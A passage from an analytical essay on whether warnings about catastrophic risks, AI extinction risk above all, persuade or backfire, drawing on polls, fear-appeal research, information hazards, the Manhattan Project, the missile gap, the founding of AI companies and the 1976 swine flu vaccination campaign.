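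The moratorium is his best evidence, because it shows how little the signatories gave up by calling for it. The comparison with other industries is weaker. Nuclear companies spent decades trying to reassure the public, which would be odd if frightening people were good for business. A reactor that might explode is hard to sell, and AI isn't obviously different. Polls also suggest that the warnings, if they are meant as advertising, have not won over the public. In an October 2026 poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans said that AI is bad for society. Investors may react differently, though, so the polling doesn't refute Serazio or Burry.

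The theory also fails to explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before anyone got rich from chatbots, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose calm words for the press and admit in private to being afraid, the opposite of what one would expect from a sales campaign. Outsiders can't check that, but former colleagues could contradict it, and the three who replied publicly all supported him.

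People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Hinton told NDTV that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has a large financial interest in avoiding a slowdown because he wants to sell more chips. A listener who discounts warnings from AI executives should discount Huang's reassurances for the same reason.

The sales-pitch argument also supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. If an executive who profits from warning about a danger would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, a listener who thought the danger was 10% likely before hearing the warning should still think it is 10% likely afterward, not 2%.

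Executives can make their warnings more credible by giving something up. Several have called for regulation, but how much they would lose from it depends on the details. Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, which relays an Axios report, says that critics in Washington objected to a draft law from Anthropic that would allow federal rules to override state rules, something the company had previously opposed. Anthropic replied that it would support an override only if the national standards were strict enough. A company would be much easier to believe if it asked for rules that hurt it more than its rivals.

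### Price and the reputation trap

Scientists who might warn of a new danger often have little money at stake, but they can lose their reputation. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that some subjects fall into a "reputation trap", where respectable researchers stay away because anyone who takes the subject seriously looks like a crank. Those who already work on it have lost their standing, so nobody reads their evidence, and the subject can't recover even if the evidence is good. Price thinks this is usually tolerable because science eventually corrects its mistakes, but the correction may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

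Price's main example is cold fusion, a possible benefit that scientists may have missed. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said that loading the metal palladium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, had produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that atomic nuclei were fusing at close to room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and the field became a standard example of bad science. Price replies that a failure to replicate is always provisional, and that checking is cheap compared with the value of a new source of clean energy. In his view, even a 5% chance that the effect is real would justify serious research.

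The case has not gone well for Price. In 2015 an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, impressed him with claims of a working reactor, and he bet at long odds that either Rossi or another company would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. Three physicists judged both bets in 2019 and ruled against him. Price concedes that there is evidence that Rossi was dishonest in his business dealings. A research programme that Google funded from 2015 also found no sign of cold fusion, although the team said it had not created all the conditions in which fusion might occur. In early 2022 Price was still at least 80% confident that the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet, were true.

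Price can reasonably reply that his argument never required cold fusion to be real. The judges were more open to the idea that the field deserved attention, and a driver who ignores a red light is reckless even if nobody gets hurt. But the theory of the trap can also make its believers too generous, because if they can explain away every sign of disbelief, they lose a useful check on their own enthusiasm. When newspapers ignored Clean Planet, Price blamed the trap, although editors may simply have thought the claims were false.

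Coxon's resignation meant giving up shares, which would deter opportunists who were only after money. Speaking out here instead puts a person's reputation at risk, which deters careful scientists but not cranks, who have no reputation to lose. The trap may therefore leave the public hearing mainly from the people whose warnings are least reliable.

Price wants scientists to avoid insults such as "crackpot" and to remember that when the stakes are high, the bar for taking an idea seriously should be low. A more practical remedy is for people with secure reputations to take up such ideas first. Price helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk partly to lend the university's good name to the study of neglected dangers, and he reports that Google's involvement made it easier for other groups to study cold fusion. However, a famous name can also lend respectability to a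 bad idea.

### When a warning joins a party

Most people can't check a warning about the climate or AI, so they rely on politicians and commentators they trust. If one party's leaders take up the warning and the other's attack it, believing it becomes a sign of which side a person is on. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but it may well affect how they get on with friends and family. If people think the other party would say the same thing regardless of the facts, they won't treat its warnings as evidence of danger.

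Americans divided along party lines over climate change even as the scientific evidence became stronger. In Gallup's surveys of the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post that draws on Deborah Guber's 2013 study of this split, warns that forceful, detailed arguments alone will not win the public over and that AI risk could divide people in the same way.

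The climate warnings may not have caused the split between the parties. Fossil fuel companies campaigned against the science, and the parties were also moving apart on many other subjects. If scientists had kept quiet, they would have avoided the quarrel, but fewer people in either party would have known about the problem.

Some politicians have already taken sides on AI. In mid-September 2026 President Trump dismissed the fears as "all a hoax" (IBTimes UK, *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*) and described efforts to limit AI as a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Other Republicans have adopted the sales-pitch argument, dismissing the warnings as a money grab (Raw Story, *'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually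 broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Because they were contradicting their own president, their statements should carry more weight with Republican voters than the same words from a Democrat. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, even headlined the same forum on AI (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

Three polls from September and October 2026 make it possible to compare voters by their politics. Politico's poll, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), grouped people by how they voted in 2024. The AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and a joint poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos grouped them by party.

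| Statement | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| There is a high risk that AI leads to human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI development should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |

There is a partisan gap on most of these questions, but it is smaller than the one on climate change in 2008. Most people in both parties want the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Because the questions differ from poll to poll, the polls can't show whether the gap is growing.

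The best evidence of a trend comes from an older poll. In December 2025, Fox News pollsters found that the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a rise of 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so worry must have grown more slowly among Republicans. The parties were therefore probably diverging on AI before Coxon resigned or Trump called the danger a hoax. Pollsters would have to ask the same question again to find out whether either event widened the gap.

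## Fear, hope and the wording of a warning

Even a trusted speaker has to decide how frightening to make a warning. Campaigners often hear that scared people stop listening and that hope works better than fear. If that is true, a vivid warning about a real danger could make people less willing to act.

One early source of this belief is a 1953 experiment by the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, in which high-school students heard one of three talks about looking after their teeth. The most frightening talk, which warned of infections, cancer and blindness, caused the most worry but the least change in habits. A week later, the net share of students who said they had improved their habits was 8% after that talk and 36% after the mildest one. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described how frightened people may defend themselves by avoiding thinking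 about the subject, becoming hostile to the speaker, or playing down the threat.

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of when fear leads to action and when it leads to denial. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a study of messages about alcohol, calls it one of the most widely applied theories of frightening messages. In the model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether the remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. The others try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger or getting angry with whoever warned them.

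Pinker's fatalists, who see no reason to make sacrifices for a doomed species, fit this last description fairly well. So the model explains how a warning could backfire, but only when the audience sees no remedy.

### The search for a backfire

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none. The researchers measured how far the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions or behavior in the direction it recommended.

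The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A typical person who got the frightening message therefore moved further in the recommended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that told people a remedy would work, or that they could carry it out, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such a statement. Witte's model was right that such statements help, but messages without them did not generally backfire.

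Tannenbaum and colleagues also divided the studies by type of message, behavior and audience, and found no group in which fear reliably did harm. The closest to an exception was a set of 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and warned against a habit that was good for people's self-esteem, such as fast driving among people proud of their driving. The average effect was −0.11, but the interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although that comparison used only 21 samples and could have missed a fair-sized difference in either direction.

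Warnings that work on average can still fail in some cases. In one experiment on smokers, a frightening message had no effect (−0.01) when it gave little reason to think that quitting was possible, but a large effect (0.81) when it gave more reason. Each comparison involved almost 280 people. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a clearer backfire. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents images of sick children to encourage vaccination, but the images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

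Some researchers still think that fear rarely works. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) limited their meta-analysis to experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured behavior. In the few that qualified, a greater threat changed behavior only when people had good reason to believe in the remedy. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, health organizations also disagree, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoring frightening messages and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective.

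Both sides agree that fear is more useful when a warning includes a remedy, but they disagree about whether it does any good without one. For warnings of catastrophe, the critics may be closer to the truth. About four-fifths of the samples in the larger analysis concerned health, and a smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung knows what to do even if the caption doesn't mention it, while someone who hears that a new technology may end humanity probably doesn't. The figure of 0.21 for messages without a remedy could therefore be too optimistic for warnings of catastrophe. Because some comparison groups received a milder warning rather than none, the analysis provides better evidence about how frightening a warning should be than about whether to give one.

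### Gloom about the climate

The best-known evidence that dire warnings about a global danger backfire comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). In one of its two experiments, students read an article about global warming that ended either with dire consequences or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending. Feinberg and Willer thought that the prospect of innocent people suffering threatened this belief, and that these students denied the problem to protect it. But the two experiments had fewer than 150 participants in total.

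Willer later worked on a far larger test that was not an exact repeat. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 messages or exercises, or a passage from a literary text. One message was deliberately full of doom and gloom. Afterward, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share climate information on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page.

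The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the others. It lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate, though not on average. It also reduced the number of trees people earned.

The result for trees is less worrying than it looks, because the messages and exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained and five other messages appeared to increase planting. The researchers suggest that people may also have felt that planting a few trees was futile against such a huge problem. That would fit Witte's model, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

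Gloomy messages made even sceptics more willing to share climate information but less willing to support climate policy. A campaigner who judged messages by how widely they spread would therefore choose the gloomy one, and might lose support among the people who most needed persuading.

Evidence that hopeful wording works better is also thin. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people more than messages about the harms of failing to prevent it. But the difference Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen found in that analysis was tiny, equivalent to a correlation of 0.03, and came mostly from studies of dental hygiene. Experts' intuitions are not much help either. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that academics predicting how the climate messages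 would affect tree planting in the United States did no better than simple rules, such as assuming no effect.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Pinker's worry that exotic dangers use up limited attention has become a standard argument about AI. The argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Nature* made this argument in the 2023 editorial that Price criticized. Britain's House of Lords has also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

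Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that talk of extinction causes the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could easily explain both the money and the talk. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk is not neutral in this dispute, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, but the point about cause and effect is sound regardless.

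Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence, a second saw five about its present harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

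The extinction headlines frightened people somewhat. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could be due to chance. People in all groups thought AI more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe.

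One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). But each participant in that experiment rated only one present harm. In the third experiment, 4,800 people rated all the harms on the list, and the impact rating was 0.11 points higher among those who had seen the extinction headlines, a difference well within the range of chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than 0.2 points looks unlikely.

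This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once. However, the participants could rate every danger highly without choosing between them, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. The critics' claim is partly about competition for that space and time. Hoes's description of the result is more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

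Government actions in 2023 provide mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October after months of publicity about extinction, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as extreme risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers, though an international meeting has good reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the publicity about extinction.

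### Extinction, jobs and children

A warning that doesn't distract people may still fail to move them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each of 1,063 people 15 sets of four. People picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Jobs and children were the strongest themes, and extinction was the weakest overall.

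The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Their paper recommends the kind of campaign that such organizations run. But they take the risk of extinction seriously and had no obvious reason to want it to come last.

More importantly, the survey had no group that saw no message, so it can't show that talk of extinction puts people off. Some theme had to come last, even if all 18 messages would have made people act. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to a tendency to avoid reminders of death, but Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the theory behind this explanation and found support for none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives,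 which is more plausible.

Even a warning about jobs, the winning theme, might lead people to retrain rather than take political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied people who had chosen to hear the bluntest version of the message. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he gave a short talk about the book at Harvard, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

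These 89 people estimated the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine gave a higher estimate afterward and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

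Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and there was no comparison group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and anyone who reacted badly may be among them. The result is slight evidence that newcomers who come to listen don't recoil from talk of extinction. It isn't evidence about people who would never go to such an event, and the survey had no question about whether anyone planned to do anything.

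### From the public to the people in charge

The participants in all these studies were members of the public, and most of the studies measured what people thought or intended. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that the frightening version of a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

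Few experiments seem to have tested frightening messages on ministers, regulators or legislators. Witte's model suggests that fear might work better on them than on the public, since they can do more about the danger. But they also know that voters seldom reward prevention.

Two American field experiments show that hearing constituents' views can change how legislators vote, although neither experiment was about fear. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled New Mexico voters about a budget proposal and sent the local results to a random half of the state's House members, who became much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) arranged for constituents to telephone randomly chosen Michigan legislators in support of an anti-bullying bill, which raised the chance that a legislator voted for it by about 12 percentage points. Both measures,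 however, were ordinary ones that cost little compared with, say, halting an industry.

The experiments also provide little evidence about repetition, because most participants saw one message once. People who hear the same warning for years may get used to it, or they may come to take it more seriously. American voters became more worried about AI between 2023 and 2025, when warnings were frequent, so they had not become indifferent. But AI was also becoming more capable and more common in those years, which could explain the rise.

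### Wording with evidence behind it

The case for including a remedy is the strongest, because it rests on experiments that gave similar people the same threat with and without a remedy. Some real warnings have an obvious remedy, such as Molina and Rowland's, which could point to spray cans that worked without CFCs. With AI, experts disagree about what would help, and a speaker who names a remedy may lose listeners who accept the danger but dislike the proposal. The health studies can't show how many listeners that would be, since hardly anyone objects to quitting smoking.

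There is also decent evidence for asking people to do one specific thing. In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they recommended a lasting change, such as regular exercise. These figures come from different studies, so other differences between vaccination and exercise may explain part of the gap. The Michigan callers also asked for something specific, a vote for a particular bill. Specific requests don't always work, though. Thiokol's engineers asked NASA not to launch below 53°F, but the launch went ahead.

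The evidence for describing a concrete, personal harm is weaker. In Tannenbaum's analysis, messages that stressed only how terrible a harm would be did not reliably change behavior. Those that also stressed the listener's own risk did, though the two estimates overlap. In the climate experiment, an exercise that made climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100, more than anything else tested, and raised it among sceptics too. But the exercise also reduced tree planting, possibly because it took so long.

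Concrete warnings can also change what people ask for. Someone who fears extinction but talks about jobs and children may win retraining schemes and safer chatbots for teenagers. Both could be good policies, but neither would do much to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public concern about everyday harms to create demand for broader rules that also reduce the extreme risks. That is possible, but their survey tested which messages people found compelling, not which laws people would support after hearing them.

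## Warnings that cause harm of their own

A warning can convince people and still do damage. It may point an attacker to a weapon he had overlooked, start a race to build the dangerous thing first, or lead a government to a remedy that hurts more people than the danger ever does. There are historical cases of each, but showing that the warning came before the harm is usually far easier than showing that silence would have prevented it.

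### Telling the wrong people

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He calls a nuclear weapon blueprint a data hazard because its details are dangerous. In an idea hazard, the general principle is dangerous even without the details, since a capable developer can work them out. Sometimes just showing that something is possible encourages others to try it.

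A warning can create an attention hazard even when the information in it is already public. Someone who wants to do great harm has more methods to choose from than he can investigate. If his opponents keep discussing one method, they help him narrow his search, and the better they are at finding their own weak points, the more useful their discussion is to him. So the fact that a danger is already public knowledge does not fully justify drawing attention to it.

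Suppressing information can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing articles about nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

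Bostrom does not estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of information. He says only that "one likes to believe" that the study of existential risks does more good than harm.

Al-Qaeda's correspondence contains an example of an attention hazard. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, who was covering the war in Afghanistan for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two used computers. According to ArtsJournal (2004), they had been stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell, and Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, had been the main user of one. In an April 1999 letter found among the files, Zawahiri told al-Qaeda's military commander that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

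Zawahiri's letter is unusually direct evidence, because attackers rarely explain where they got an idea. But he may have exaggerated. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and newspapers around the world covered the attack, so al-Qaeda could have got the idea without Western officials. Its weapons programme never led to a mass poisoning. The officials who gave the warnings were also trying to get better defences, a benefit Zawahiri had no reason to mention. If they made a mistake, it was to dwell on how easy the weapons were to make, since that helped attackers more than it helped anyone planning a defence.

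### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States, feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt took more than two months to see Alexander Sachs, the economist who was to deliver it. Szilard and his friends took the delay to mean that the president didn't think the danger was serious. On 19 October Roosevelt wrote back to Einstein that he had set up a committee to study uranium.

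Not much happened for nearly two years after this letter. The committee first met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, and its first research grant was $6,000. In May 1941 a review under the physicist Arthur Compton concluded that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the review did not persuade Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, that uranium research would be useful if America soon went to war.

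A British report changed Bush's mind. In the spring of 1940 the British had set up a group code-named the MAUD Committee, which built on calculations by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Its draft report, which reached Bush in July 1941, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rarer form of uranium that fissions easily, would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* calls the report the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible, and the Nuclear Museum dates the start of the real American effort to it.

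Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, without waiting for a new review by Compton. In November that review broadly agreed with the British, though its estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms. Roosevelt gave his handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, after Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Compton's original date of 1945 was right and the British date was about two years too early, but people acted on the more optimistic British report.

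Without Einstein's letter, Frisch and Peierls would presumably have done the same calculations, and Bush would have received the same MAUD report. The Americans would have had less research to build on, so their bomb might have come a few months later. Even a short delay could have mattered a great deal, because they tested the first bomb in July 1945 and the war ended in August. But the letter alone did not start the project, and fear of Germany would have reached Washington anyway. The MAUD report reminded its American readers that scientists in Germany had discovered fission and that a large part of a leading institute there was working on uranium.

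In 1942 the Germans gave up on building a bomb in time to use it in the war, but the Americans didn't know that. Einstein later regretted signing the letter to Roosevelt. The warning was reasonable given what he knew in 1939, because the chance of a German bomb was far from negligible and the loss would have been immense if Hitler had got one first.

Szilard and Einstein wrote privately to President Roosevelt, and the MAUD report was secret. Even so, according to the Department of Energy, internal British discussions of the report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the work on a bomb. Bostrom explains why a country that is already stronger than its enemies may lose by rushing to develop a new weapon. The further ahead it gets, the faster its secrets may leak, so both sides end up with more destructive weapons and the lead is no bigger than before. His argument concerns a country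 that is ahead, though, and in 1941 the Americans thought they were behind.

### A missile gap that did not exist

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, a secret committee warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Newspapers reported its conclusions within weeks. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets might have 100 intercontinental missiles around 1960 and 500 a few years later. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961, satellite photographs and other intelligence showed that the Soviets had only a handful of launchers, far fewer than the Americans.

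The harm came from a false belief that Khrushchev had helped spread. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so this case falls outside it.

Pinker blames the missile gap for setting off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, but the timing only partly supports this. Eisenhower had made long-range missiles a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. Kennedy's government also continued a huge build-up after it knew that there was no gap, ending with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, later said that Congress would not have accepted fewer, and the Air Force had wanted many more. The warning very likely helped to create that political pressure, which continued after the gap was disproved. But the armed services and the missile manufacturers had their own reasons to want more missiles, and Sputnik would have frightened voters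 even if nobody had made a forecast.

### Did warnings about AI create the AI companies?

Some critics say that the people who feared artificial general intelligence (AGI) did the most to bring it closer. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) makes this case most fully, going through the leading companies one by one.

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 with the explicit aim of building AGI. Landau-Taylor says its first investor, Peter Thiel, met one of the founders at an event held by the institute that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up to study the dangers of AI. Thiel was a donor to the institute, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also invested early in DeepMind. Salon (2024) accuses Tallinn of using his own money to start and sustain the AI race he fears.

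OpenAI is connected to the movement through a conference on AI safety in early 2015, where Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever both signed an open letter about safety. By the end of the year, they were among OpenAI's founders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on reducing the risk from AI, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former employees founded Anthropic, citing concerns about safety. Landau-Taylor adds that the movement's conferences helped these companies recruit from 2015 to 2022.

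Several of the people involved have said much the same. In early 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A few months later he told Musk, in an email that came out in a lawsuit, that nobody could stop the development of AI and that it would be better if somebody other than Google developed it first. Musk has said that he helped found OpenAI because he thought Google's leaders were careless about the danger. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his 2015 email lends that claim some support.

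Warnings weren't responsible for all of these links. Tallinn could have warned about AI without investing in a company, and Open Philanthropy could have done so without giving one a grant. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI before Thiel funded them, so the movement mainly gave them money and introductions. The case against warnings is strongest for OpenAI, because its founders acted partly out of fear of the danger. Anthropic's founders were also worried about safety, but they were already building advanced models at OpenAI and might well have stayed there without those worries.

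Landau-Taylor also says the result was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement why an awareness campaign would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both found this risk quite plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it. This is his memory of a private conversation, though it is consistent with the later regrets of several people who helped the companies get started.

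The usual reply is that somebody would have built such systems anyway. Several developments that led to them did not depend on anyone's fear of extinction. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google bought their small company the next year, and Facebook soon opened a laboratory under Yann LeCun. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Meanwhile, demand from video gamers was funding better and cheaper graphics chips, which also suit neural networks.

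This is a good reply to the claim that warnings made the technology possible, but they may still have sped it up. OpenAI spent large sums on ever bigger language models when many researchers thought this was a poor bet, and ChatGPT's success then pushed its rivals to hurry. As an illustration, suppose that a project starting in 2016 needed six years. Without OpenAI, a similar one might have started in 2021 but needed only three, because of faster chips and more published research. A five-year delay at the start would have become a two-year delay at the end, from 2022 to 2024. People close to the movement have guessed that the real speed-up was anywhere from about five years to more than ten, without much calculation behind either figure.

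Even an agreed figure wouldn't settle whether the warnings did more harm than good. Without them, fewer people would have used the extra time to work on safety, and the leading laboratories might have cared less about safety.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that people who said AGI was close gave AI companies free publicity, made them far richer than their products justified, and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He connects this to a dispute between Amodei and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and for drones that attack without human control. Hegseth rejected his terms, and Altman signed a contract with the government instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

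That hedge is necessary because the American military was already buying AI to analyze drone footage in 2017, long before most of these warnings. Marcus's argument also depends on his low opinion of the technology. If customers pay for language models because they do useful work, warnings explain much less of the companies' wealth. He is more convincing when he says that warnings from independent people can make a company's sales claims more credible.

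### The 1976 vaccination campaign

Decision-makers can also heed a warning and choose a bad remedy. In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. The virus resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and tests suggested it had infected as many as 230 soldiers there. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the plan in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

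Vaccinations began in October. The government stopped them in December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine, because some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Investigators later counted 532 recently vaccinated people with the syndrome, of whom 32 died. Some would have fallen ill anyway, but the vaccine seems to have caused a little under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix.

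Without the warning there would have been no campaign and no injuries from it, but that does not show the warning was a mistake. The 1918 pandemic killed about 0.65% of Americans, which would be roughly 290,000 of the 45 million people vaccinated. If the vaccine had prevented half of those deaths, it would have saved about 145,000 people. Counting only deaths, vaccination was then worth its risk if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.02% (32 deaths attributed to the vaccine divided by 145,000). Medicine had improved since 1918, so the true threshold was higher, but it would still have been low.

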